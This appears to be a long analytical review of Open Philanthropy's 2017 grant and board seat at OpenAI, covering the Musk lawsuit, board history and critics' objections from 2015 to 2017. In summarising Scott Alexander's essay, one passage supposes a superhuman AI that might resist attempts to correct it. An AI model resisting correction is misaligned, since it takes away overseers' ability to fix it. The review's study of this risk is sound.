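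OpenAI's need for money became urgent in the summer of 2017. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year, with spending to rise exponentially after that. On 21 July Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and later become a government project.

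Negotiations broke down in September because Musk wanted control and Brockman and Sutskever feared what he might do with it. Musk told them to leave or continue as a non-profit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. By November, Brockman was writing in his private notes that he and Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", a profit-making company with a stated public purpose. He estimated that they would need at most $150 million for 2018. OpenAI says the founders told Musk they would eventually have to raise $10 billion.

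Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. In its charter, published that April, OpenAI said it expected to need substantial resources. In March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a company under the non-profit's control that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and said publicly that it would need billions of dollars. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, as the newsletter article *A Billion-Dollar Myth* recounts.

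| Subject and date | Public at the time | Known to insiders | When and how it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pledge, late 2015 | $1 billion in commitments | Musk proposed the figure and promised to cover any shortfall | OpenAI's reply to Musk's lawsuit, March 2024 |
| Legal form, 2015 | A non-profit | Musk had suggested a company with a parallel non-profit | Emails released during the lawsuit |
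| Computing from Microsoft, September 2016 | A partnership, announced that November | Draft terms of $60 million of computing for $10 million | Emails released during the lawsuit |
| Capital needs, July 2017 | Little beyond the original pledge | Up to $10 billion of hardware, and a for-profit from 2018 | OpenAI's collection of emails, December 2024 |
| Brockman's preferences, November 2017 | Still a non-profit | He and Sutskever wanted a b-corp | Pre-trial disclosure, made public in January 2026 |
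| Restructuring, March 2019 | A capped-profit company that needed billions | Altman had been arranging to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft since at least December 2018 | The main facts at once, the earlier talks in December 2024 |

### How far to trust what the lawsuit released

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, withdrew the case and refiled it. OpenAI first released his emails that March (Fortune, 2024). Brockman's notes became public because the two sides had to exchange documents before the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in the January order that sent the case to trial (Roytburg, 2026, *Musk vs. Altman*).

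Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the same day's notes, in which Sutskever called his preferences "not set in stone" and told the others he could be happy in a non-profit. It also quoted a ranking that put a b-corp first, a well-funded non-profit second, and leaving to start something else third. The longer excerpts make Brockman look less settled on a b-corp. But OpenAI, like Musk's lawyers, chose which passages to quote, and it did not remove the line in which Brockman expected Musk to complain, correctly, that they had not been honest with him.

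The trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026, added sworn recollections to a written record that was already largely public. Brockman testified that he had never promised Musk any particular corporate structure. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers played recorded testimony from two former leaders, Tasha McCauley and Mira Murati, to show that the leadership thought it needed huge outside investment. This testimony needs support from documents of the time, because it is later recollection and because one side or the other called each witness to help its case.

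A reviewer can learn almost nothing about 2017 from the verdict in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, because nobody ruled on whether the founders had broken a promise. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes the verdict as "essentially on a technicality". Musk said he would appeal.

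### Was commercial pressure the obvious default?

Critics of the 2017 grant often argue that any laboratory pursuing advanced AI was bound to end up serving investors. By March 2017 the commercial pressure on the whole field was plain, and Open Philanthropy had described it in its own publications. Muehlhauser cited the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that once AI products earn money, even small improvements are worth large sums and attract more research funding. Russell added that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began. Karnofsky made the same comparison and listed the large private laboratories founded since 2010.

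OpenAI might have resisted commercial pressure, because its founders had chosen the non-profit form to keep that pressure out. But an outsider could see that a non-profit can't sell shares, and that OpenAI was competing for researchers and computers with some of the richest companies in the world. A careful person in March 2017 could therefore defensibly have put the chance of OpenAI taking on investors within five years between one in five and one in two, which would make the outcome foreseeable but far from obvious.

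The critics' claim is more accurate for insiders from July 2017 onwards. By then, Brockman's path to a for-profit company was the working plan, and the September dispute was about who would control the company. But in January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that they should do their best to remain a non-profit. The 2017 emails support criticism of how people behaved after that summer more strongly than criticism of the original grant.

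### Could anyone have foreseen the scale?

From mid-2017, insiders could have predicted how big and expensive AI would become, since Sutskever was predicting exponential growth in spending. Outsiders could have predicted it after 2018 or 2019, once *AI and Compute* had shown the trend and OpenAI's restructuring announcement had put the spending in the billions. Musk, no longer involved, wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Defenders sometimes reply that nobody could have predicted this, which is wrong for both groups after those dates.

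Even insiders such as Sutskever, who had the best information available, were only partly right. He was right about hardware, but in the email with the $10 billion estimate he also expected that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. His prediction of convincing chatbots in the same forecast was much more accurate. He focused on self-play, although large language models would prove more important. Nothing in his forecast would have led a reader to expect that OpenAI, then a non-profit with 55 staff, would be worth $852 billion by the time of the trial.

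Judging the grant depends on when the insiders changed their minds. In both of its 2024 accounts, OpenAI dates its realisation that it would need vast amounts of computing to "early 2017", which could mean before the grant. But its December collection has no emails under that heading between February 2016, when Sutskever still ranked clusters below ideas, and June 2017. OpenAI also had a motive to date the realisation early, because its defence was that the need for capital had forced it to change its structure. Unless a document from January or February 2017 shows otherwise, the defenders' claim remains plausible for the month that matters most.

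### What a well-connected funder could have learned

What a decision-maker could have learned with reasonable effort depends on whom they could ask. In March 2017, a member of the public had only OpenAI's announcements. A funder offering $30 million could ask how much of the pledged $1 billion had arrived, how much the laboratory expected to spend in five years, and whether its leaders had discussed a for-profit arm. Failing to ask such easy questions would be a mistake, whatever happened afterwards.

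Open Philanthropy had unusually good access to AI researchers. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that the advisers he consulted most on AI timelines were close friends, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei was working at OpenAI by the time Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky added that his 10% estimate relied on many undocumented conversations, and that he could not feasibly share everything behind it. Because Open Philanthropy used private conversations to set its priorities, it can't fairly ask to be judged on the public record alone.

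Friendship has limits as a source, though. Amodei may have owed OpenAI confidentiality, and a safety researcher may not have known what the founders were discussing about money. Several kinds of document would show what Open Philanthropy was actually told:

- Notes and emails from its talks with Altman and Brockman before March 2017 would show which questions it asked and how they answered.
- Budgets and forecasts that OpenAI supplied with its request would show whether the plans ran to tens of millions of dollars or to billions.
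- Messages between Karnofsky and his friends at OpenAI would show what he heard informally.
- OpenAI's board papers from 2017 to 2019 would show what he learned as a director, which bears on how he used the seat but not on the decision to pay for it.

If Altman warned Open Philanthropy about a for-profit arm, that warning would count fully against Open Philanthropy. If it asked about OpenAI's plans and was told only that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, a later change of plan would count little against it. If it never asked, the reviewer would have to estimate what an honest answer would have been in March 2017, and there is little documentation from that spring.

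In June 2015, Altman suggested Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, as one of five people to govern the new laboratory. In Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complains that "dustin donated but doesn't even show up personally". He probably means Moskovitz, though the notes give no surname. Neither of these released documents shows what anyone told Moskovitz or Karnofsky about OpenAI's plans. Karnofsky's name does not appear on the 2017 emails in OpenAI's collection, but OpenAI blacked out several of the recipients.

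## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

Most of what OpenAI told Open Philanthropy in private has not been made public, but Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant in March 2017, before anyone could know how it would turn out. A reviewer can therefore check the decision against the aims Open Philanthropy stated at the time. However, the published account would probably have left out any private doubts about Sam Altman or Elon Musk, because OpenAI's staff read it before publication and the person who investigated the grant reviewed it but did not write it.

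### The terms and the reasons

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined the board and shared oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

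Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an industry organisation that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought such organisations would be essential to providing a good place for technical safety research, making concern about AI risk respectable, and shaping policy once transformative AI looked near. Relying largely on its technical advisers, it judged that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met these criteria. DeepMind belonged to Google, so a charity could hardly have obtained a seat on its board.

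Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It expected those benefits to include a better understanding of AI research, relationships with leading researchers, and a say in how OpenAI approached safety. But it also thought that general support was "likely beneficial on its own", so it saw some value in helping OpenAI's research.

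OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had disagreed at first. OpenAI launched with an emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought might be wise, or might be dangerous if some breakthroughs needed to stay secure. By March 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to the cautious view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected some in future.

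Open Philanthropy predicted that the size of the grant would surprise people, and said that explaining its full thinking would be prohibitively difficult. It said it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also distrusted plans for more than ten years ahead, and preferred a relationship that could adapt to many situations to funding one line of research. OpenAI had other sources of money, so the grant would not make it too dependent on one funder.

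Open Philanthropy also planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one before any renewal. To judge the result, it would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, and how far the two agreed about the risks. None of these questions concerned harm. In its published case, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether the money might speed up AI, whether its name might draw people to OpenAI who would then work on making AI more capable, or what would happen if OpenAI stopped being a pure non-profit.

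Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties at the end of its account. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and both shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy had talked to OpenAI's leaders, safety organisations and other AI laboratories.

### What else Open Philanthropy could have done

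OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the proposal that became the grant. A grant limited to safety research was therefore a real alternative. It would have associated Open Philanthropy with the work it cared about most, probably for less money. But OpenAI could then have spent less of its own money on safety, and Open Philanthropy would have learned little about the board's larger decisions.

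Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, so by its own reasoning, general support without a board seat would have made little sense. It also seems to have given up little extra to get the seat. Someone on the funder's side later explained that young organisations commonly give board seats to large backers, and that Altman had offered the seat as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy could decline.

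If Open Philanthropy had given nothing, it would have stayed free to criticise OpenAI and would still have had contacts there. Two of its advisers already worked at OpenAI, and one of them was about to become Karnofsky's brother-in-law. The board seat should therefore be judged by what it added to these relationships, mainly a vote and the right to see the board's papers.

In November 2015, according to emails released by OpenAI, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. If that plan survived, a director would have had one vote among several on the releases that mattered most. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the non-profit's tax filings, lists five directors for 2017: Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, the chief operating officer Chris Clark and Karnofsky. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*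 also includes Ilya Sutskever. On either count, every director except Karnofsky was a founder or an executive. A careful funder could have seen in March 2017 that its director would have to persuade the others, because he could not outvote them.

The same $30 million could also have gone to groups that worked only on safety. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A critic later estimated that it could have supported an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade at 2017 costs, or about four years at 2020 costs. But Open Philanthropy disliked providing too much of any one group's budget, and said it was already less comfortable with the share it provided to its other AI safety grantees. In its view, the size of those groups limited them more than a lack of willing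 donors did. If so, the OpenAI grant probably reduced giving in later years more than it reduced safety work in 2017.

### The 2024 dispute

In 2024, Stephen Fowler started a long argument about the grant on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He contended that OpenAI was plainly failing to put safety ahead of research that makes AI systems more capable. He called this the default outcome, because people rarely turn down huge profits and power. He added that decision-makers have nothing at stake if they suffer no consequences, and he wanted everyone involved in the grant to lose their say over AI safety.

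Defenders answered that bad behaviour by OpenAI would not prove that the grant was bad. Open Philanthropy had wanted influence, and it can be worth trying to influence an organisation that will probably go wrong. One defender thought, with little confidence, that the grant had probably done more harm than good, but still considered it an excellent bet given what was known at the time. Fowler then accepted a sharper version of his claim, in which the grant was so obviously bad in 2017 that people should have much less trust in everyone who made it.

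That version needs evidence from 2017, when a turn towards profit was foreseeable but far from certain. One reply to Fowler was that OpenAI had no profit-making arm when it received the grant. Others answered that non-profits can also accumulate wealth and power, and that anyone promising to build human-level AI deserved unusual suspicion. This is a reasonable argument for caution, and a funder could have made it in March 2017.

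The fact that the critics' prediction came true does not show that the board seat was a poor purchase. When OpenAI set up its profit-making company in March 2019, the non-profit's board kept control of it. Fortune (2019) reports that the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Karnofsky's vote therefore gained formal authority over a much richer organisation just as the prediction came true. The critics are right about the bet only if a careful person in 2017 would also have expected commercial pressure to make the board's formal authority useless in practice.

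Fowler's best-known evidence that the grant had a weak effect on governance is the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Defenders pointed out that bettors on prediction markets had thought it plausible that he would not return. If he had stayed away, critics would hardly have called the effect weak. Fowler replied that Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI much better than the average bettor did. That is true, but it does not show what Open Philanthropy should have expected in 2017. The make-up of the 2017 board supports his doubts about the board seat better than the events of 2023 do, because Open Philanthropy could see who was on the board when it decided to make the grant.

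Some defenders of the grant also judged it by its results. On 18 November 2023, the day after the board removed Altman, one of them wrote that it still seemed like a good bet as of 5:36 that afternoon. Giving a time implies that the verdict could change with the news, but whether the grant was a good bet when it was made depends only on the information available in March 2017.

Critics have a stronger argument about credibility. They say that the grant let OpenAI present itself as safer than it was, and encouraged people who worried about AI risk to take jobs there. Some defenders agree that the staff mattered far more than the money. One strong supporter of the grant guessed, in an earlier discussion, that people with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI. This was an intuition with no stated method, and the supporter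 doubted that the grant had brought most of those people there. But if a tenth of the effect came from Open Philanthropy's endorsement, the grant would have brought AI forward by between two and a half weeks and three and a half months, which is comparable to any effect the money could have had.

Fowler accused Open Philanthropy of taking seriously the idea that giving everyone access to powerful AI could be safe. After another participant in the argument quoted the passage in which Open Philanthropy described its disagreement with OpenAI, he accepted that his reading was probably wrong.

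### What the money changed

The grant was a large part of OpenAI's funding at the time. Defenders often call it trivial by comparing it with money OpenAI received later. Microsoft's 2019 investment alone was $1 billion, about 33 times as large. The table uses tax filings collected by ProPublica and assumes that OpenAI received $10 million of the grant in each calendar year.

| Year | Contributions to OpenAI's non-profit | Its spending | $10 million as a share of contributions |
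|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | No grant yet |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 30% |

Over the three years of the grant, Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about a quarter of all contributions to OpenAI. Spending fell sharply in 2019 because OpenAI's main work had moved into the new company. At the 2018 rate, $30 million would have covered about seven months of spending.

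Someone on the funder's side, after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant. That is plainly right, since OpenAI had already spent $11.2 million in the year before the grant. They thought that without the money, OpenAI would most likely have raised funds and created its for-profit arm sooner, or its first donors would have given more. If OpenAI would otherwise have sought investors sooner, the grant slightly delayed the turn to profit that critics object to.

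The suggestion about the first donors looks weaker now. They had publicly promised $1 billion but gave much less. According to the Mendocino Voice, Altman testified in the 2026 trial that Musk stopped giving $5 million a quarter after he failed to get his way, and that this left OpenAI with very little time before its money ran out. Musk had been giving at twice the rate of Open Philanthropy. Altman had a legal interest in stressing how short of money OpenAI was, but the filings also suggest a shortage. At the end of 2018 the non-profit's assets exceeded its debts by only $2.2 million. Without two instalments from Open Philanthropy, and with everything else unchanged, its debts would have exceeded its assets by about $18 million.

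Without the grant, OpenAI could have sought more money elsewhere. Altman testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, so other people were willing to give. OpenAI could also have hired fewer people or run fewer experiments.

Critics of the funder's account replied that running fewer experiments matters when research depends on luck. One compared OpenAI's work to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough impressive enough to attract large investors. OpenAI received about $117 million in contributions from 2017 to 2019, enough for 117 draws and a 69% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99^117). With $30 million less, the chance falls to 58% (1 − 0.99^87). The 1% is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that nobody would have replaced any of the $30 million. If someone had, the 11-percentage-point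 difference would be smaller.

The funder's side rejected the comparison. Investors back research laboratories because of the founders' reputation and small milestones, so without the grant OpenAI would only have needed to raise another $30 million at some price. OpenAI's founders were well known, and Microsoft invested within months of the restructuring, so at least part of the money was replaceable. The grant's money most likely caused a speed-up of no more than a few months.

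If OpenAI could easily have found the $30 million elsewhere, that helps the grant's defenders less than it seems to, because OpenAI must then have wanted something else from Open Philanthropy or simply liked the idea of working together. Hoffman argued in 2017 that OpenAI was getting an ally's approval. The less the money mattered to OpenAI, the more of the grant's effect must have come through this endorsement, which Open Philanthropy did not discuss in its published case for the grant.

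### What became of the seat

Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI's leaders privately planned a for-profit company in the summer of 2017. His position improved over the next two years. Musk left in February 2018, and Loeber found that by March 2019 OpenAI listed eight directors, only three of whom worked there. If the other outside directors had agreed with Karnofsky, they could together have overruled Altman.

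The payments ended after three years, but Karnofsky stayed on the board. Open Philanthropy's published account mentioned neither a time limit on his seat nor a right to choose his successor. A commenter on Loeber's timeline said the arrangement covered only three years, after which Karnofsky could suggest a replacement but not impose one.

The personal ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed then became a serious problem. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report, based on three unnamed sources, that a senior scientist and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out and, when that failed, left to form Anthropic. The scientist was evidently Dario Amodei, by then Karnofsky's brother-in-law. If the report is accurate, Karnofsky was among the directors they asked. A reviewer would need the board's minutes to know whether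 he took part in the decision.

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021. Karnofsky resigned that autumn, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI made no announcement at the time. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked Toner to succeed him, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

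The holder of the board seat then received less information than a director should expect. Toner later said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In an interview that Hetzner (2024) describes, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty.

Three outside directors left between January and July 2023: the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements, so the board shrank from nine members to six. In November, Toner and three colleagues removed Altman. He returned, and she resigned at the end of the month. Toner (2023) said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that nobody had meant to slow OpenAI down.

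### Separate findings

The reasoning was defensible but incomplete. In March 2017 a careful funder could believe that transformative AI might come within 20 years, that OpenAI might be important if it did, and that an outside director worried about safety would be worth having. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was betting on a small chance. But it published a list of benefits and no list of harms, although faster AI progress and the credibility the grant would give OpenAI were both easy to foresee. This judgment would be more favorable if an internal memo turned up that weighed those harms and the prospect of a profit-making OpenAI. It would be much harsher if notes showed that OpenAI's leaders had described such plans before March 2017 and that Open Philanthropy went ahead without asking for safeguards.

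Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing its conflicts of interest, but it handled them badly, even judged by what it knew then. It relied heavily on its advisers to identify the leading laboratories, and two of those advisers worked at one of the laboratories they were helping to assess. For its seat on OpenAI's board, it chose Karnofsky, who had the closest family and household ties to OpenAI's staff. Anyone could see that these ties might one day make it hard for him to act independently, even though nobody could have predicted Anthropic. This judgement would be less harsh if records showed that independent experts had ranked OpenAI just as highly and that someone without such ties had made the final decision, or if there were evidence that OpenAI would have accepted nobody but Karnofsky.

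Execution of the grant looks poor from outside, though the best evidence about it is confidential. Open Philanthropy paid for a board seat but seems to have had no lasting right to name a successor, and its director, Karnofsky, had to give up the seat after four and a half years. One participant in the LessWrong dispute argued that losing the influence was a bigger mistake than buying it. But people close to the funder say that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the leaders' agenda, and a forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes she could not describe for legal reasons. Nobody can check that second-hand report without the details. Board papers from 2017 to 2021 showing that OpenAI changed decisions at Karnofsky's urging would reverse this assessment of the execution.

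The outcome so far is disappointing by Open Philanthropy's own aims, and whether the grant did net harm is uncertain. The line of directors that began with Karnofsky ended with Toner's resignation. An October 2025 deal with regulators left the non-profit's board formally in charge of the business, with a stake that OpenAI valued at $130 billion, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In September 2026 the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. His years of research and government work explain the appointment without the 2017 grant, so anyone crediting it to the grant would need to show how one led to the other.

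The disappointing result should hardly change a reviewer's view of how well Open Philanthropy reasoned, because it knowingly made a bet that would usually fail. If careful bets of this kind fail 80% of the time and careless ones 95%, a reviewer who was 70% confident that the funder had been careful should be 66% confident after seeing the bet fail. Evidence that the grant did damage could count for more, if careless funders cause damage much more often than careful ones. To find such evidence, a reviewer could ask OpenAI's early safety-minded recruits whether the grant influenced their decision to join, and could check OpenAI's 2017 and 2018 budgets for projects that would have stopped without the money.

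## Objections made at the time as a test of foreseeability

Faster AI progress and borrowed credibility now look like obvious risks of the 2017 grant, so it matters whether anyone described them in writing at the time. Unlike a later claim to have had doubts, a dated objection does not depend on memory. It also shows that someone who did not know the outcome could identify the risk from the information available. Readers can check the critic's other predictions too, which people tend to leave out when they recall having been right.

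One objection is weak evidence that a bad outcome was foreseeable, because almost every large decision has critics. Suppose 100 large decisions all ended badly. Thirty were bad bets, meaning that a careful person would have refused them on the available information, and 70 were good bets with bad luck. If critics objected to 9 in 10 of the bad bets and 8 in 10 of the good ones, they would have objected to 27 bad bets and 56 good ones. Bad bets would then make up 33% of the 83 decisions that drew objections, compared with 30% of all 100. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1.

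Suppose we count only the objections that correctly said how things would go wrong, and critics made one against 4 in 10 of the bad bets (12) and 1 in 10 of the good ones (7). The ratio is then 4, and the chance that a decision that drew such an objection was a bad bet rises to 12 ÷ 19, or 63%. These figures are invented, but the gap between 33% and 63% shows how much the estimate depends on what the critic wrote.

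### Three tests for an old objection

The reviewer should check whether the objection named the mechanism that later caused the harm, because a critic who wrote only that a project would end badly will seem right about any failure. To do this, the reviewer should write down each step the critic predicted and compare it with what happened.

An objection was available to the decision-makers only if it existed before they decided and they had read it or could easily have found it. One published a month too late still shows that an outsider could work out the problem, and it counts in full against later choices, such as continuing to pay.

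An objection is weaker evidence if the critic also objected to many good bets. One measure of this is the share of bad bets the critic objected to, divided by the share of good ones. The ratio is 1 for someone who objects to every bet, and 4 for someone who objects to 8 in 10 bad bets and 2 in 10 good ones. Critics who repeat each other's argument should count roughly as one critic.

The same tests apply to early warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried, reactions to MIRI's secrecy and early doubts about Anthropic.

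### Alexander's case against open AI

Scott Alexander published his objection to OpenAI, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex days after the laboratory launched. He was responding to an interview in which Musk said that many AIs were probably safer than a few and Altman said that everything the group developed would be available to everyone.

Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start even. Dr. Good hopes that having the best researchers will give him a long lead. If he publishes his work, he gives up that lead, and the most careless person in the world then determines how fast AI is developed.

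He accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since many roughly equal AIs would stop any one owner from becoming too powerful. But he feared a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from weak AI to something far beyond human ability. Evolution took millions of years to produce hominids with spears, who needed only tens of thousands more to build nuclear weapons. Developers might likewise need a few basic principles to build an AI as clever as a cow, and then only have to add more simulated neurons to make it superhuman. Tests on the cow-level system would reveal little about the superhuman one, which might also resist attempts to correct it.

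Alexander thought the benefits of openness were too small to justify that risk. He argued that competitors had overtaken Microsoft when it seemed unbeatable, and that governments could regulate or break up an AI monopoly. He also thought that even a world run by Google would be much better than human extinction.

He ended less confidently. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was intensifying and that teams were moving faster than anyone expected. OpenAI looked to him like an act of desperation by Dr. Good, and he hoped its leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

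Others were debating the same question. The blog post *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015) also compared open AI to open nuclear technology. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, concluded that more openness looked mostly beneficial in the short term but that its long-term effects were complex. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by defending open source and disputing the fast takeoff. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that the AI safety community disagreed about openness.

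### Who had read it

Alexander's essay easily passes the availability test. Open Philanthropy lists it as one of only three sources for its account of the grant, alongside two documents from OpenAI. OpenAI's later, more cautious statements reasonably answered Alexander's worry about openness, but not his warning about a race.

OpenAI's founders had read the essay too. A court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) shows that on 2 January 2016 Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Hassabis ran OpenAI's main rival, so he had an interest in discouraging it. Ilya Sutskever summarised the essay fairly, then wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that until then sharing everything was right "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

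The public learned of this exchange only when OpenAI released part of it in March 2024. Alexander's critique was therefore accurate about OpenAI's public promises, but the founders privately did not intend to keep those promises once the technology became dangerous.

### Hoffman's two posts

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Paul Christiano, published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) soon after the grant.

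He thought that if OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), OpenAI's existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind could have used a comfortable lead to pause and check its work before doing anything dangerous, but if a credible rival was close behind, each team would trust itself more than the other and might skip safety steps to finish first. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help other competitors who might care less about safety.

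Hoffman thought it more likely that the research was not very relevant. In that case OpenAI was diverting money, attention and talent from groups that worked on the long-term problem, such as MIRI. Karnofsky would spend some of his limited time on OpenAI. OpenAI would also dominate the field's public image, so newcomers who wanted to work on AI safety would find an organisation focused on making AI more capable.

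In his second post, about the price of the board seat, Hoffman answered people who thought $30 million was cheap because it was only 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment. He took the low price as a sign that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's public support more than its money. When a commenter suggested that the money might matter, he replied that the grant would then be enlarging an organisation that increased the risk. He worried most that people who came to the subject a year later would see Open Philanthropy funding both OpenAI and MIRI, hear no criticism, and assume there was a consensus.

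Open Philanthropy announced the grant in March 2017, and the earliest dated comments on Hoffman's first post are from 3 April, so his posts can't show that it ignored him when it made the grant. Still, within weeks of the announcement, an outsider using mostly public facts had found two harms missing from Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant. The posts count more heavily against its later decisions, including how it used the board seat and whether it spoke up about OpenAI's problems.

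### What people replied in 2017

Christiano, who worked at OpenAI but said he was speaking only for himself, gave the fullest answer. He agreed that OpenAI was not yet investing much in alignment and that many groups are harder to coordinate than few. But he thought a well-intentioned newcomer could almost as plausibly improve coordination as harm it. He argued that if Musk expected Google and DeepMind to act destructively, it would be strange for him to leave AI to them just because adding a competitor makes things worse, all else being equal. Christiano also doubted that openness mattered much, because access to hardware and researchers would limit future work far more than access to the results of 2017.

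Other commenters disputed Hoffman's facts. One pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious laboratories before OpenAI existed, so it was wrong to describe a two-party race. Hoffman conceded that he might have been misled about DeepMind's importance. Andrew Schreiber argued that a race had already begun and that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go, had done far more than OpenAI to start it in Asia. Jeffrey Ladish thought that people who cared about safety would gain credibility among AI researchers by making real advances, which MIRI could not offer.

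Sarah Constantin objected that the grant looked like nepotism from outside, given Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI's staff. She also noted that a funder who pays for influence can hardly account for its results in public, because the influence happens in private.

### Which parts came true

| Claim made between 2015 and 2017 | Later events |
|---|---|
| Careless developers would build dangerous AI from work that OpenAI published (Alexander) | OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for months in 2019 and later kept its main models closed |
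| After a few basic principles, AI might improve mostly by getting bigger (Alexander) | Scaling drove much of the progress, but over years rather than in one sudden jump |
| A second strong laboratory would make a race more likely (Hoffman) | ChatGPT set off a commercial race in 2022, with many more than two competitors |
| OpenAI's research was probably not very relevant to superintelligence (Hoffman) | OpenAI became one of the leading companies trying to build human-level AI |
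| The grant would serve as an endorsement (Hoffman) | Critics and some defenders agree that the endorsement drew safety-minded staff |
| Outsiders would be unable to check the funder's influence (Constantin) | The best evidence of what Karnofsky achieved on the board is still confidential |

Critics now mostly blame OpenAI for becoming too commercial and secretive. In a lawsuit quoted by Fortune, Musk's lawyers call it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, which is close to the opposite of what Alexander feared. The claim that Alexander's essay proves OpenAI's path was foreseeable is therefore unclear unless it specifies which part.

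His warning may not have come true partly because people heeded it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* observed that posts like Hoffman's can helpfully prevent the outcome they predict, and Sutskever's email shows that a founder considered the argument. But *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that Altman had already told Musk in June 2015 that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to. The essay may have strengthened this existing reservation, but it probably didn't create it.

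Hoffman's second post rested partly on a mistaken premise. He called OpenAI a billion-dollar non-profit, but a commenter pointed out that a pledged billion dollars might not be in the bank, and tax filings later supported the commenter. Hoffman had an answer for that case, but the low price is no longer evidence that OpenAI wanted an endorsement.

His prediction of a race was more accurate. He named a mechanism, and the competition after 2022 broadly resembled it. But a critic could make the same prediction about any new AI laboratory, including one that turned out to be harmless or useful, so it is weaker evidence of a bad bet than a prediction specific to OpenAI would be. If critics made this objection to 6 in 10 bad bets and 4 in 10 good ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and the objection would raise the chance of a bad bet from 30% to 39%.

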